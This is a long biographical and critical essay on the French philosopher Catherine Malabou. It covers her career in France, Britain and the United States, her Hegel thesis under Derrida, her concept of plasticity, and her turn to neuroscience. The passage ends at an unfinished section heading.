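# Catherine Malabou: from Derrida's student to philosopher of plasticity and the brain

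## Education and academic posts in France, Britain and the United States

Catherine Malabou (born 1959) is a French philosopher whose work centers on a single concept, plasticity, which is the power to receive, give and destroy form while resisting being bent at will. She found the concept in Hegel and applied it first to the brain and then to artificial intelligence. Readers outside French philosophy are likely to encounter her name in discussions of those two subjects or in a list of Jacques Derrida's students, though she dislikes being introduced as one.

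Biographers disagree about some basic facts of Malabou's career, so the choice of source matters. Malabou gives a short first-person account on her Kingston University staff page, *Ms Catherine Malabou*. She gave her papers to the University of California, Irvine, in two gifts, in 2016 and 2022. Corral (2017), in *Guide to the Catherine Malabou papers*, lists one box, an oversize folder and nearly 80 gigabytes of digital material that archivists have yet to process. The box holds student exercises from 1976–77, a first draft of her doctoral thesis with Derrida's notes, letters from Derrida, and a film of the thesis defence. The fullest year-by-year record is by Yūji Nishiyama (西山, 2021), who translated her book on Hegel into Japanese. His chronology, in *可塑性の哲学* ("The Philosophy of Plasticity"), relies partly on Malabou's interviews and autobiographical writing, so it is not a fully independent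 check on what she has said elsewhere.

### From Limoges to the doctorate

Malabou comes from Sidi Bel Abbès, in what was then French Algeria, and went to school in Limoges, in central France. Philosophy is compulsory in the last year of French secondary school, and she told Flores Peña (2017), in *Interview with Catherine Malabou*, that she immediately saw it as a way of challenging authority. In 1977 she moved to Paris and entered the preparatory classes (*classes préparatoires*) at the Lycée Henri-IV. Secondary schools run these intensive courses for students who have already finished school, preparing them, usually over two or three years, for the entrance examinations of the most selective French colleges.

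One of her teachers in those classes told her that she would never succeed because she was a woman. She recalled the remark thirty years later, without naming the teacher, in an interview published as *A Conversation with Catherine Malabou* (Malabou and Vahanian, 2008). She speaks warmly of Pierre Jacerme, who introduced her to Hegel and Heidegger at Henri-IV.

In 1979 Malabou won a place at one of the *écoles normales supérieures*, state colleges that choose their students by competitive examination and pay them a salary while they study. In English, "the École normale supérieure" nearly always means the school in the rue d'Ulm in Paris, where Derrida had studied and then taught. Malabou's school was in the suburb of Fontenay-aux-Roses and was then the women's counterpart of a men's school at Saint-Cloud. The Fontenay and Saint-Cloud schools merged during the 1980s, which is why most biographers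 write "Fontenay-Saint-Cloud" and why Malabou's own page has both names in one line and only "Saint-Cloud" in another.

She also studied at the Sorbonne, but it is uncertain which one, because more than one successor kept the name when the old University of Paris broke up around 1970. Malabou writes "University of Paris-Sorbonne". Her Spanish translator, Durán Rojas, writes in *¿Un porvenir para la dialéctica?* that she studied at a separate institution, Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne, and completed a master's thesis in 1981 and a DEA (a research diploma taken before a doctorate) in 1985, both on modern German philosophy, particularly Kant and Hegel. Malabou's own account ought to count for more, but people use "the Sorbonne" loosely, and Durán Rojas is more specific. The 1981 date also fits a dissertation from that year in the Irvine box.

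Malabou then passed the *agrégation*, the national competition that recruits teachers for French secondary schools. The state sets the number of places each year and ranks the candidates. In philosophy, the *agrégation* is close to a requirement for a university career, even for people who never intend to teach in a school.

Malabou met Derrida in 1986 and asked him to supervise a thesis on Hegel. Derrida is known for deconstruction, a way of reading philosophical texts that shows how their basic oppositions depend on what they exclude. While writing the thesis, she directed a programme at the Collège international de philosophie from 1989 to 1995. Derrida had helped to found this Paris institution, which runs open seminars and doesn't award degrees. Her programme was titled "What is reading?" and explored that question through Hegel.

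Malabou defended her doctoral thesis in December 1994 before a jury chaired by Bernard Bourgeois, a leading French translator of Hegel. The other members were Denise Souche-Dagues, Jean-François Courtine, Jean-Luc Marion and Derrida. The jury had expertise in Hegel and phenomenology, and was not made up of Derrida's allies. The thesis, which argues that Hegel's philosophy has a future because it is plastic, came out as a book in 1996.

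Biographies differ on three details of this doctorate, the first being the institution. Christian Hänggi writes in the European Graduate School's *Catherine Malabou* that she submitted the thesis at the École normale in Fontenay-Saint-Cloud, and the bibliography in Monoskop's *Catherine Malabou* also lists an École normale. Malabou herself writes, in a statement reprinted on the same Monoskop page, that she took the degree at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school for the social sciences where Derrida taught. Durán Rojas agrees with her. There seems little reason to doubt her account, since she had been a student at the École normale and wrote the thesis at the EHESS, and the two are easy to confuse.

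The Canadian arts organisation 221A's *Catherine Malabou* lists Derrida and Marion as joint supervisors, and Corral's biographical note describes Malabou as a student of both. Malabou credits Derrida alone, both on the Kingston page and in *Deconstructive and/or “plastic” readings of Hegel* (2015). Marion was on the jury, which is probably why the other accounts include him.

The exact day of the defence is uncertain. Corral dates the film of the event 12 December 1994 and a folder of defence papers with Derrida's notes 15 December. Either could be the date of the defence, an error, or the date of something else, such as the notes. Nishiyama gives only the month. Durán Rojas dates the thesis 1995, which is too late.

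### Nanterre, and why Malabou left

Malabou was a *maître de conférences* at the University of Paris X Nanterre from 1995 to 2011. A maître de conférences is a tenured university teacher who ranks below a full professor. Hänggi translates the title as "assistant professor", which understates the rank because an American assistant professor has no tenure. Nishiyama's Japanese translation, which corresponds to "associate professor", is closer.

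A maître de conférences normally needs an *habilitation* to become a full professor. Candidates earn this qualification with a body of research well beyond the doctorate. It also entitles them to supervise doctoral students, but it does not guarantee a chair. Malabou obtained hers at the University of Strasbourg in 2003, with a book on Heidegger and a shorter book that is partly an intellectual autobiography. The author's note to Malabou (2003), in *La plasticité*, still lists her as a maître de conférences, and by then also as the editor of a philosophy series at the publisher Léo Scheer.

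In July 2007 Malabou had the same rank, and she was angry about it. "I suffer greatly from social exclusion," she told Noëlle Vahanian, adding that her colleagues had all published far less than she had and that she still had no chair. She was answering a question about prejudice and had just told the story of the teacher at the preparatory classes. She also complained that people always introduced her by way of a man's name, as a specialist of Hegel or of Derrida.

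Ten years later Malabou gave Flores Peña a different explanation, based on manners. University teaching in Paris had felt to her like "a form of intellectual prison house". She said that she forgot to say "Professor" before speaking and never learned to flatter, and that this had affected her career for a long time. Then, around the time of her 2022 book on anarchism, Ramos asked her in *Catherine Malabou* how the university system had taken her move from Hegel to the brain. "Very badly", she answered. She said her thesis on Hegel had won her the post at Nanterre, but once she "stopped caring for only one author", it became obvious that she would never count as a specialist in anything. French academics, she said, expect a scholar to devote a whole life to one object of study, and so she "had to leave at some point".

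At different times Malabou has blamed her sex, her lack of deference and her change of subject for her not becoming a professor in France. All three explanations could be true. The dates lend some support to the last. Until 2003 she didn't have the usual qualification for a chair, which is enough to explain her rank before then, and her first book on the brain appeared in 2004. Almost all the time in which she might have been promoted therefore came after her turn to neuroscience. One would expect this if the turn hurt her chances, but a shortage of chairs would produce the same pattern. The records confirm that she stayed at one rank for sixteen years, but the only evidence here about the motives of those who might have promoted her is her own account.

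In 2007 Malabou complained to Vahanian that she had found no support in the United States either, and that the "feminist community" had turned out to be a myth. Yet that same year the American philosopher Judith Butler, a prominent feminist theorist, invited her to the University of California, Berkeley, as a visiting professor, which was her first long stay in the country. Hänggi's list of her American teaching also includes the New School in New York, Buffalo, Wisconsin, UCLA and Johns Hopkins. Malabou may have meant that nobody had offered her a permanent job. She told Ramos that she held many visiting professorships before she found a position in Britain.

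### Kingston, Irvine and the European Graduate School

That position was a professorship at the Centre for Research in Modern European Philosophy (CRMEP) at Kingston University, in south-west London, which she took up in 2011. The centre works on French and German philosophy, while most British philosophy departments belong to the analytic tradition. It began at Middlesex University in the 1990s and moved to Kingston in 2010, when Middlesex closed it and Kingston took in several of the staff. To mark the move, Kingston announced a partnership with the philosophy department of the University of Paris 8, with exchanges of staff and students and a joint plan for a new master's programme (Kingston University, 2010).

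Malabou's connection with Irvine goes back at least to 2002, when she spoke at a conference there alongside Derrida. It became formal when she gave the Wellek Library Lectures, Irvine's critical theory series named after the literary scholar René Wellek. Her lectures dealt with intelligence and led to her book on artificial brains. Hänggi dates them to 2014, while Corral calls her the 2015 Wellek lecturer. The 2015 date is somewhat more likely to be right because Corral was writing for the host university's library, though her guide does contain some errors.

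In 2016 Irvine appointed Malabou to a visiting chair, which she describes as the same one-semester post that Derrida had held. Corral gives her title as Distinguished Visiting Professor of Comparative Literature, from the spring quarter of that year. Nishiyama says she started in comparative literature at Berkeley in 2017, apparently confusing two campuses of the University of California. She also teaches at the European Graduate School, a private institution in Switzerland, and has held the Spinoza Chair in Amsterdam.

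Kingston suspended new PhD admissions to the centre, and in February 2024 dozens of philosophers, including Butler and Jürgen Habermas, signed a letter of protest. On 26 February 2025, a dean emailed students a proposal to close the whole Department of Humanities. According to Times Higher Education's *Kingston axes philosophy centre in humanities department shutdown* (2025), the dean cited rising costs, fewer overseas applicants and falling demand for the courses. Cashmore (2025) notes that four of the centre's staff had already been through the closure at Middlesex. On 11 April the university confirmed that it would end all undergraduate and postgraduate provision in philosophy and English. Network23's *Carry on Cutting* (2025) quotes the announcement at length, but it is an anonymous blog strongly hostile to the management, so its quotations are more useful than its commentary.

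The centre survived by leaving Kingston. It held a relaunch in Bloomsbury on 2 October 2025, which Université Paris 8's *Cycle de conférences publiques du CRMEP. Automne-Hiver 2025* (2025) advertised along with five public lectures. The Institute for Modern and Contemporary Culture's *Posts from October 2025* (2025) confirm that the University of Westminster hosted the lectures. By March 2026 the centre's doctoral students were describing it as a "now independent institution" in a call for papers (CRMEP, 2026), although the conference they were planning for June was still to take place at Kingston. Malabou was not among the five lecturers, but this is weak evidence about whether she still belongs to the centre, since a lecture programme need not include all staff.

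Sources differ slightly on her current posts. In late 2025 Kingston listed her as Visiting Professor in Modern European Philosophy, no longer as professor, and it is unclear when her title changed or whether the closure caused it. In October 2025 Leiden University's *Honorary doctorates for Safiya Umoja Noble and Catherine Malabou* still listed her as a professor at the centre "at Kingston University", as well as at the European Graduate School and in comparative literature at Irvine. The Kingston entry was out of date, because the centre had by then relaunched elsewhere, but the other two posts are probably current. Some online biographies add a post at New York University, but Leiden, Kingston and the European Graduate School do not mention it, so it remains unconfirmed.

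Leiden University awarded Malabou an honorary doctorate on 9 February 2026, at the annual ceremony marking its foundation. Susanna Lindberg, Leiden's professor of continental philosophy, sponsored her and presented the degree. The university's *‘Universities are changing, but they remain essential to society’* cites her contributions to continental philosophy and her interdisciplinary approach, including her appeals to philosophers to be more open to the natural and social sciences. By her own account, her refusal to stay within one specialism had deprived her of a career in France.

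## The thesis on Hegel and the work with Derrida

In the thesis she began in the 1980s, Malabou set out to show that the system of Hegel (1770–1831) is open to the future. French philosophers at the time generally treated him as a thinker they had already dealt with. Hegel explained both history and thought by a dialectic, a process in which a thing changes through its own contradictions and keeps what it overcomes. The process leads to what he called absolute knowledge, the stage at which thought understands the whole path behind it. Readers can easily conclude that nothing new can happen after that stage, and so that the system is closed.

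### Why Hegel seemed to have no future

Clemens (2010), in *The Age of Plastic; or, Catherine Malabou on the Hegelian Futures Market*, traces the French view of Hegel back to a seminar that the Russian émigré Alexandre Kojève gave in Paris in the 1930s. The seminar was on the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), in which Hegel follows consciousness from bare sensation up to philosophy. Kojève told his audience, which included Jacques Lacan and Georges Bataille, that history had ended, in the sense that time still passes but nothing essential happens in it.

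The German philosopher Martin Heidegger reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. As Dudley (2006) explains in a review of *The Future of Hegel*, Heidegger read Hegel as a philosopher who comprehends the past but cannot speak of the future. Heidegger's French heirs inferred that Hegel also had nothing to offer the future.

Derrida had made his own contribution in 1974 with *Glas*, whose title is French for a death knell. Malabou told Ramos that the book "equates Hegel with death", and that she knew a thesis on Hegel's future would put her in a strange position with Derrida. Her summary is a little unfair to him, because he was looking for whatever Hegel's system could not absorb, not declaring the system dead. According to Clemens, Derrida gave Hegel the greatest possible importance, and spent ten years showing that philosophers who believed they had escaped Hegel had not.

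### What Malabou means by "plastic"

Her way out was a word she found, as she put it to Ramos, in a neglected corner of Hegel's system. "Plastic" comes from the Greek *plassein*, to mould, and can describe either what takes a form, like clay, or what gives one, like plastic surgery. In French, *plastic* is also an explosive, and *plasticage* is bombing with it. Malabou uses all of these senses, so her concept covers destroying form as well as receiving and giving it.

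The definition also includes resistance, which she usually explains with marble. She told Vahanian that once a sculptor has carved the block, nobody can return it to its original state. Marble doesn't spring back like an elastic material, such as a rubber band, and unlike a fluid, it keeps its shape. In her interview with Ruda and Hamza, *An Interview with Catherine Malabou*, she adds that marble resists deformation once it has become a sculpture. Plasticity therefore lies between fixity and fluidity. A plastic thing is open to influence, but it keeps the shape it is given and resists further change.

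Some critics have taken plasticity to mean perpetual change. Williams, in *Following Catherine Malabou*, replies that they have confused it with elasticity. An elastic thing can go through endless shapes because none of them lasts, whereas a plastic thing keeps the shape it takes.

Marble is a good example of plasticity's irreversibility but a poor example of its capacity to give form, since a block of marble doesn't carve anything. The subject that Malabou finds in Hegel would have to shape itself.

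### The argument of *L'avenir de Hegel*

Hegel uses "plastic" mainly to describe Greek art, above all sculpture, and Greeks such as Pericles and Socrates, whose characters seemed to him as complete as statues. Commentators have usually confined the idea to ancient Greece. Malabou starts instead from two of Hegel's prefaces, to the *Phenomenology* and to the 1831 edition of the *Science of Logic*, in which he says that philosophical writing itself should be plastic.

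She then turns to the subject. People ordinarily treat the subject of a sentence as something fixed that they can attach descriptions to. Hegel argues in the preface to the *Phenomenology* that in a philosophical sentence the subject passes over into what the sentence attributes to it, and changes as it does. Malabou told Vahanian that Hegel uses "plastic" there to define subjectivity. Strictly speaking, he applies the word to the exposition, and she extends it to the subject. The extension is natural, though, because Hegel needs a plastic exposition only if its subject changes.

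Malabou reads Hegel's subject as plastic because it both receives and gives form. She adds that these two capacities turn into each other and are not separate faculties. The three parts of the book trace this plasticity through Hegel's accounts of human beings, God and philosophy.

For human beings the key is habit. Someone learning the piano starts with movements that a teacher imposes. After enough repetition the movements become the player's own, and the player can use them to play something the teacher never taught. In the words that Dudley quotes, a person "ends by willing or choosing what came to him from the outside". Something accidental has become part of what the person essentially is. Animals form habits too, but for Malabou human habit is special because of language, which lets people give thought a form that others can perceive.

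In part two, Malabou answers theologians who object that Hegel's God obeys logical necessity and so can never surprise anyone. She draws on Hegel's interpretation of the death of Christ, which treats the death of God as an event within God, who negates himself and takes on another form. She concludes that this negativity is not a weakness or lack, and calls it God's plasticity. Christianity also introduces a new kind of subject, which claims complete autonomy and regards habit as merely mechanical. Hegel therefore has to deal with two conceptions of the subject, the Greek and the Christian, each with its own way of relating to time.

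In the last part, Malabou argues that absolute knowledge ends only one kind of time, and that a new one begins which combines the Greek and the Christian. She describes it with the French idiom *voir venir*, literally "to see coming", which can mean both being sure of what is coming and waiting because one doesn't know. She thinks Hegel's future includes both necessity and surprise. She insists that he never denied chance, and that what his philosophy means still depends on readers, who must let it change them and give it a new form in turn.

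*Aufhebung* is Hegel's term for an operation that cancels something and preserves it at the same time. Malabou argues that Hegel applies this operation to itself. If he does, the dialectic itself has a future, because the way things change can also change, and reaching absolute knowledge doesn't fix the rules for good.

Dudley finds Malabou's case powerful, but regrets that she almost completely ignores Hegel scholarship in English, which had already rejected the idea that Hegel denies contingency. The view of Hegel's system as closed was largely French. Dudley also mentions the American philosopher David Kolb, who doubts that a truly open way of thinking could still comprehend and reconcile things in Hegel's strong sense. Clemens sees a related difficulty in Hegel's claim that philosophy completes itself by looking back. Malabou makes a good case that Hegel's system allows for transformation,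 but it is less clear that it allows for anything it could not eventually absorb. Derrida pressed her on this point.

### Derrida as supervisor and critic

Malabou told Ramos that there was "a bit of struggle between us" during the years when Derrida supervised her. She added that he was so open and generous that it was very easy to convince him of the plasticity of Hegel's concepts. She had told Vahanian that before she met Derrida she wasn't a philosopher, only a student of philosophy.

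Malabou said she would call herself Derrida's follower only if following could mean going ahead of the teacher. She took this sense of the word from his book *The Post Card*, which discusses a picture he had come across of Socrates writing while his pupil Plato stands behind him and dictates.

In an essay that the Hegel Society of Great Britain printed in 2000, Malabou says it had only recently occurred to her to ask whether her reading of Hegel was deconstructive at all. In writing the thesis she had followed a rule from *Of Grammatology*, by her supervisor, Derrida: a reader should look for a relation the writer has not noticed, between what he controls in his language and what he does not. A word that Hegel used more or less in passing suited this rule, but it led her to what she calls a resistance of Hegel's text to its own deconstruction.

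Derrida answered at length in "A Time for Farewells", whose subtitle describes it as Heidegger read by Hegel, read by Malabou. He welcomed the book as relevant and new. He wrote that French philosophers had an "active and organized allergy" to Hegel's dialectic and had comfortably believed for decades that Hegel's legacy was over. But he asked whether anyone can ever see what is coming. He suggested that a true future might be a farewell to anticipation, to giving form and even to mourning, one that no dialectic can take up. Such a farewell would not be plastic, and it might be what Hegel failed to think.

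Derrida's text on the thesis is a critical study of a book already in print. He published it as an article in the *Revue philosophique* in 1998, and it became a preface with the English translation, Malabou's *The Future of Hegel* (2005). Biographies are misleading about when it appeared. Hänggi writes that the thesis came out in 1996 "with a long preface by Derrida". This sounds as if the preface was in the French book, but it seems clear that it was not. The heading of a British review, *Catherine Malabou, L'Avenir de Hegel* (1999), lists the French edition without a preface, though such headings often leave prefaces out.

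### A book of travels

In 1999, a year after the article, Malabou and Derrida published *La contre-allée*. The title means a side lane that runs along a main road. According to the copyright page of the English edition, *Counterpath* (2004), Malabou wrote the long study *L'écartement des voies* ("The Parting of the Ways"), subtitled "Drift, Arrival, Catastrophe", and Derrida contributed extracts from a correspondence of letters and postcards.

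Malabou's text consists of quotations from Derrida with her commentary. She shows how often Derrida, whom few would think of as a travel writer, refers to places and routes. She connects these with "spacing", his term for the gaps and distances without which signs could not mean anything. The publisher calls the result a "counter-Odyssey". Philosophers have often compared Hegel's dialectic to the voyage of Odysseus, who gets home in the end, whereas a traveller in Derrida's sense may drift or arrive somewhere that was never the destination.

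Derrida's postcards interrupt this study at intervals. He read Malabou's text as it grew and wrote to her from Istanbul, Porto, Athens and Laguna Beach, near the Irvine campus where he taught. The tone is relaxed, but the subjects include distance, exile and death. He had tried a similar arrangement in 1991, when he wrote the autobiographical "Circumfession" for Geoffrey Bennington's book about him. The postcard form suits his disagreement with Malabou, because he had challenged her about arrival a year before, and his cards keep arriving in the middle of her argument.

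### Plasticity in place of writing

Malabou made her break with Derrida explicit in a short book published in English as *Plasticity at the Dusk of Writing* (2009). Bibliographies date the French original to 2004 or 2005, around the time of Derrida's death in October 2004. The book is partly an intellectual autobiography, and it argues that Derrida's leading concept is outdated.

That concept is writing, by which Derrida meant much more than marks on paper. A written sign still functions when its author is absent, and has meaning only through its differences from other signs. Derrida argued that the same is true of speech and of experience in general. In his view, what people take to be simply present always depends on a "trace", a mark of something that is absent and was never fully present.

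Malabou uses the term "motor scheme" for a concept that organises the thought of a whole period. Writing could play this role in the 1960s, when linguistics, genetics and computing were all concerned with codes. She believes that plasticity has since taken over. She qualifies this by saying that plasticity can characterise the organisation of thought and being only "momentarily", so one would expect another concept to replace it some day. But it is hard to see what would prove that a period has one leading concept, and geneticists still talk about codes.

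Derrida was suspicious of form because he associated it with presence, with things that are simply there and complete. The trace, in his account, has no form of its own. Malabou replies that one form can turn into another, so philosophers can think about change without leaving form behind. In 2007 she went further and told Vahanian that "difference" may be the wrong word for the relation between receiving form and giving it. For a student of Derrida this is a large concession to Hegel, since the French philosophers of Derrida's generation had used difference as their main concept for opposing his dialectic.

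She gave a more personal account in an interview with Henricus (2019), *Tomorrow's Imperative*. Derrida had introduced grammatology, the study of writing, as a positive science, and then given up the project. Around 1990 Malabou noticed new themes in his work, such as the messianic and the "utterly other". She considers this a theological turn, though many of his disciples deny it. She said that something in her resisted, and that "you might call it my rationality". If the date is right, her doubts began four years before she defended the thesis. She says they were secret at first, which would explain why so little of them shows in the 2000 essay, though she was recalling them almost thirty years later.

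There is much to be said for Derrida's position. If a person can give form to whatever happens, then everything that happens eventually becomes part of that person's own development, and nothing comes fully from outside. Death is the hardest case. Someone who mourns successfully turns the dead friend into a memory and carries on, enriched or at least intact, but the friend is still gone, and no new form makes up for that. Saying that Hegel leaves room for surprise doesn't answer this objection, because the surprise in *voir venir* still belongs to someone who is waiting for it. The poet and theorist Fred Moten has a similar worry about Malabou's later work. According to Williams, he wants to keep open the possibility of a rupture from outside, which a system that only transforms itself would exclude.

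Malabou's best reply is that an event that never took any form would make no difference to anybody. It could not change a life or a law, and a philosopher could do little but keep announcing it. Hänggi reports her view that even the event of justice, which Derrida placed beyond all calculation, is open to human action. Derrida thinks the most important things matter to us without taking a form and that giving them one already betrays them, while Malabou thinks whatever cannot take a form belongs to religion rather than philosophy.

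Malabou's later books suggest that Derrida's objection stayed with her. In her work on destructive plasticity, in which damage creates an unrecognisable identity, she looks for a negativity that produces nothing useful and redeems nothing. Williams contrasts this with Hegel's negativity, which is always productive. Malabou's version is close to the loss without return that Derrida had found missing from her Hegel book, although she still describes it as a change of form.

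### The master's body, and the university

*Sois mon corps* ("Be My Body"), which Malabou wrote with Judith Butler and published in 2010, returns to the passage of Hegel that Kojève made famous. In it, two people fight for recognition. One gives in out of fear of death and becomes the servant of the other, the master, who enjoys what the servant makes. But the servant gives form to things by working and is formed by the work, while the master only consumes.

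According to Hänggi, the authors share the thesis that the master orders the servant to be his body for him. The master delegates his body to the servant to feed and look after in his place, and denies that it is his. This raises the question of whether people can ever detach themselves completely from their bodies, and the opposite question of whether they are ever completely attached to them.

Hänggi doesn't say which question is Butler's and which is Malabou's, but their other work suggests which one each emphasizes. Butler had argued in *The Psychic Life of Power* (1997) that people who try to renounce the body end up more stubbornly attached to it, because the effort keeps them busy with nothing else. On this view the master's order must fail. Malabou's plastic subject can always become something else, which makes complete attachment the more doubtful idea. Both think a person forms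 their body in dealing with others, so their disagreement is narrower than the one with Derrida, whom they also discuss in the book.

Malabou was still arguing with Derrida more than twenty years after his death. On 10 February 2026, the day after she received her honorary doctorate, she was due to lecture at Leiden on the situation of the university today. According to Leiden University's announcement, *IPH Prof. Catherine Malabou “On the Plasticity of the Unconditional”*, she would start "from and against" Derrida's "University Without Condition". In that lecture from the late 1990s, Derrida claimed for the university an unconditional freedom to question everything in public, and admitted that no such university exists. He thought no circumstances could shape the unconditional, whereas Malabou describes it as plastic in her title.

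## From Hegel's plasticity to the brain

Malabou came to neuroscience by chance. She was already working on plasticity in Hegel when she saw, in a railway station, a science magazine about the plasticity of the brain and memory. She told Ramos that she bought it and discovered that plasticity is a central concept in neurology. She did not tell Ramos when this happened, but she told Henricus that she began reading about the brain around 1990.

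Malabou concluded that there were many "passage points" between Hegel and the brain, and that plasticity might be a property of all systems. A shared word doesn't establish this, since engineers also call metals plastic. The comparison depends on whether the brain, like Hegel's subject, takes in influences and gives them a new form.

### How experience changes a brain

A synapse is the junction between two neurons. When an electrical impulse reaches it, the first neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a tiny gap and makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire. In the 1940s the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another. Researchers later observed lasting increases in strength, which they call long-term potentiation (LTP). A lasting weakening is called long-term depression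 (LTD), which is unrelated to depression as an illness.

Malabou's favourite example is the piano. In an interview with Grau and Zahm for the magazine *Purple*, she said that the connections a pianist uses every day grow because more and more neurotransmitter crosses them, which also brings increasing pleasure. In people who don't play, she said, the same connections become "depressed".

She is right that practice strengthens connections and that neglected ones tend to weaken, but some of the details are wrong. A synapse can also grow stronger because the receiving neuron adds receptors, and greater strength does not mean greater pleasure, since LTP also occurs when an animal learns to fear something. Particular patterns of activity trigger LTD, so it is more than the effect of disuse, and learning depends on it. Malabou gives a better account in her first book on the brain, published in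 French in 2004 and in English as *What Should We Do with Our Brain?* (2008), where she explains that a learner acquires the right movements partly because LTD weakens the signals behind the wrong ones. She also told Grau and Zahm that Prozac adds dopamine, but it acts mainly on serotonin.

In the book, LTP and LTD are one of three forms of brain plasticity. The second occurs during development, when the brain produces more cells and connections than it will keep. Malabou compares the death of the surplus cells to the work of a sculptor's chisel. The third is repair. After a stroke on the right side of the brain has paralysed the left arm, some movement may return as the left side of the brain takes over part of the work. Malabou also describes Denis Chatelier, who received two new hands in Lyon in January 2000, four years after losing his own, and whose brain learned to control them. The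 neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, who wrote the foreword, is more cautious, warning that a healthy area can replace a damaged one only in very limited ways and that performance suffers.

Some of the book's biology is now out of date. Malabou says the human brain has around twenty billion neurons, but the usual estimate today is about 86 billion. She reports new neurons in the cortex of adult primates, but later work found no sign that adult humans add neurons there, and researchers still disagree about the hippocampus, a region important for memory. This does little harm to her argument, which depends on changes in the connections between neurons rather than on new cells.

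Her use of stem cells is more open to challenge. She suggests that they may be the paradigm of plasticity, because some of those in adult skin had apparently changed their destiny by turning into nerve or muscle cells. Biologists later traced many such reports to contaminated samples or to cells that had fused with others. They can now reprogramme skin cells in the laboratory, but there the biologists cause the change, rather than the cells themselves.

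Malabou also exaggerates how new the idea is. She told Grau and Zahm that until very recently people thought of the brain as a rigid organ. But the American psychologist William James wrote about the plasticity of nervous tissue in 1890, and defined plasticity as having a structure that yields to an influence, but not all at once. Her own definition is similar and also includes resistance.

### From synapses to refusal

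Malabou begins the 2004 book by adapting a sentence she attributes to Marx, that people make their own history without knowing it. (Marx's famous version says that they do not make it as they please.) She says that people also make their own brains without knowing it. There is very good evidence that experience leaves lasting differences between brains. But saying that people make their own brains goes beyond this evidence, because much of what shapes a brain, such as a first language or a violent home, is not the person's choice.

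She then asks why people with plastic brains do not feel free. She answers that they have learned to mistake plasticity for flexibility, the capacity to be bent into any shape. A flexible person can take a form but cannot give one, and Malabou calls flexibility "plasticity minus its genius". She relies on the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello, who studied how management literature changed between the 1960s and the 1990s. In that literature, the manager who gave orders from the top was replaced by one who connects people in temporary networks, prizes mobility, and may even speak of "flexible, neural" teams. Meanwhile, scientists stopped describing the brain as a telephone exchange or a computer with a central programme, and began to describe it as a network without a centre. Malabou thinks the new pictures of management and the brain make each other look natural.

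People who cannot keep up suffer as a result. Malabou compares how society sees an unemployed person about to lose benefits with how it sees someone with Alzheimer's disease, since both appear to have dropped out of the network. She objects that recovery from depression has come to mean becoming flexible again, though she doesn't deny that depression has a basis in the brain or that drugs can treat it.

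The management texts are real evidence that managers borrowed the language of networks. It is much harder to show that neuroscientists unconsciously justify flexible labour, and Malabou's examples, which include a medical brochure and popular magazine headlines, are weak evidence for it. Daniel Smith (2012), in a review essay with the same title as the book, calls this chapter brilliant but wants to know how brain and society are supposed to shape each other. Jeannerod also sees a limit to the analogy, because brain regions have specialised roles that depend on connections laid down in the embryo, so they are not as interchangeable as the ideal employee. He adds that people in the Middle Ages had the same brain as people under capitalism.

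Malabou then asks how activity in neurons becomes thought. The neurologist Antonio Damasio starts from a "proto-self", the brain's unconscious map of the state of the body. In his account, the map changes when a person meets an object, the brain represents that change, and consciousness develops from this without a break. Malabou accepts that the mind has a material basis, but objects that words such as "translation" and "narrative" do not explain how neuronal activity becomes thought. She proposes a fourth plasticity, between the proto-self and the conscious self, which she says neuroscientists have never considered. It works by conflict, as in Hegel's dialectic. The neuronal and the mental resist each other, and the self emerges through a series of small explosions.

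Malabou presents this as a supposition. She writes "we must suppose" and "I would postulate", and calls the theory "meta-neurobiological". She ends by demanding that people refuse to copy a world in which they are expected to be docile, and that they sometimes explode with rage. This demand follows from the biology only if the fourth plasticity has the role she gives it, and no experiment supports that.

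### Leys's criticism, and whether politics can follow from biology

The historian of science Ruth Leys attacks this point in *On Catherine Malabou's What Should We Do with Our Brain?*. She finds the solution hard to assess because Malabou only sketches it. As far as Leys can tell, Malabou thinks every form already contains its own contradiction and that this is good. But if change is bound to come, nobody needs to worry about bringing it about.

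Leys also argues that Malabou has not solved the problem of mind and body. Saying that thought arises across a gap between nature and history restates the problem without explaining how thought crosses the gap. Malabou then says that the neuronal and the mental do not speak the same language. Leys finds this almost laughable, because the philosopher Paul Ricoeur had said much the same in a debate with the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, and Malabou calls Ricoeur's position untenable. Malabou also criticises Damasio for explaining by metaphor, but she uses metaphors herself when she writes of explosions and creative bursts.

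Leys's last objection concerns intention. To explain how a brain could become free, Malabou quotes Jeannerod's view that intentional action generates new properties and doesn't merely keep the organism stable. But the debate about mind and brain is largely about how a physical thing can have intentions at all, and Leys concludes that Malabou has assumed the very thing she needs to explain.

Leys misquotes an important sentence. Malabou writes that the mental draws its identity from "the disappearance of the neuronal", and Leys omits "the disappearance of", which expresses the idea of negation that Malabou takes from Hegel. Restoring these words does not fix the argument, because neurons keep firing while a person thinks, and it is unclear in what sense they disappear. Leys's comparison of Malabou with Ricoeur is also slightly unfair. According to Malabou, Ricoeur believed that knowledge of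 the brain teaches us nothing about ourselves, whereas she thinks that thought is nature in conflict with itself. Still, Leys is right that neither explains the transition, and her objections about metaphor and intention seem to me decisive against the fourth plasticity.

Even a complete theory of the transition would not justify Malabou's politics. A clerk who learns to bow his head and a striker who learns to organise a picket both change their synapses by the same mechanisms, so the biology gives no reason to favour the striker. Malabou's argument also uses "resistance" in two senses. Marble resists because it is hard, and a brain resists similarly when its established connections make it slow to change. Political resistance is refusing, for reasons, something one could have accepted. A stubborn habit of obedience would count as resistance in the physical sense, but it is the opposite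 of political resistance.

Biology can rebut the claim that human nature requires people to adapt endlessly, since brains have limits and people also shape their surroundings. Smith reads the book this way, as a critique of ideology. On that reading, Malabou only has to stop others from deriving politics from synapses, not do so herself. I think this part of the book survives Leys's criticism, but it is a much weaker claim than that the brain itself resists such demands.

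In 2018 Ruda and Hamza suggested to Malabou that a scientific claim about plasticity becomes political only when a philosopher sets it against the ideology of flexibility. She replied that the brain has always had a political meaning, "metaphorical perhaps", as the organ of command. She added that people have thresholds of resistance, and that burn-out, trauma and depression show what happens when others cross them. This argument is better than the one about explosions because it is based on harm, though she wasn't replying to Leys. It still needs evidence about how work affects people, and the moral premise that employers should not harm them.

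### When damage makes someone else

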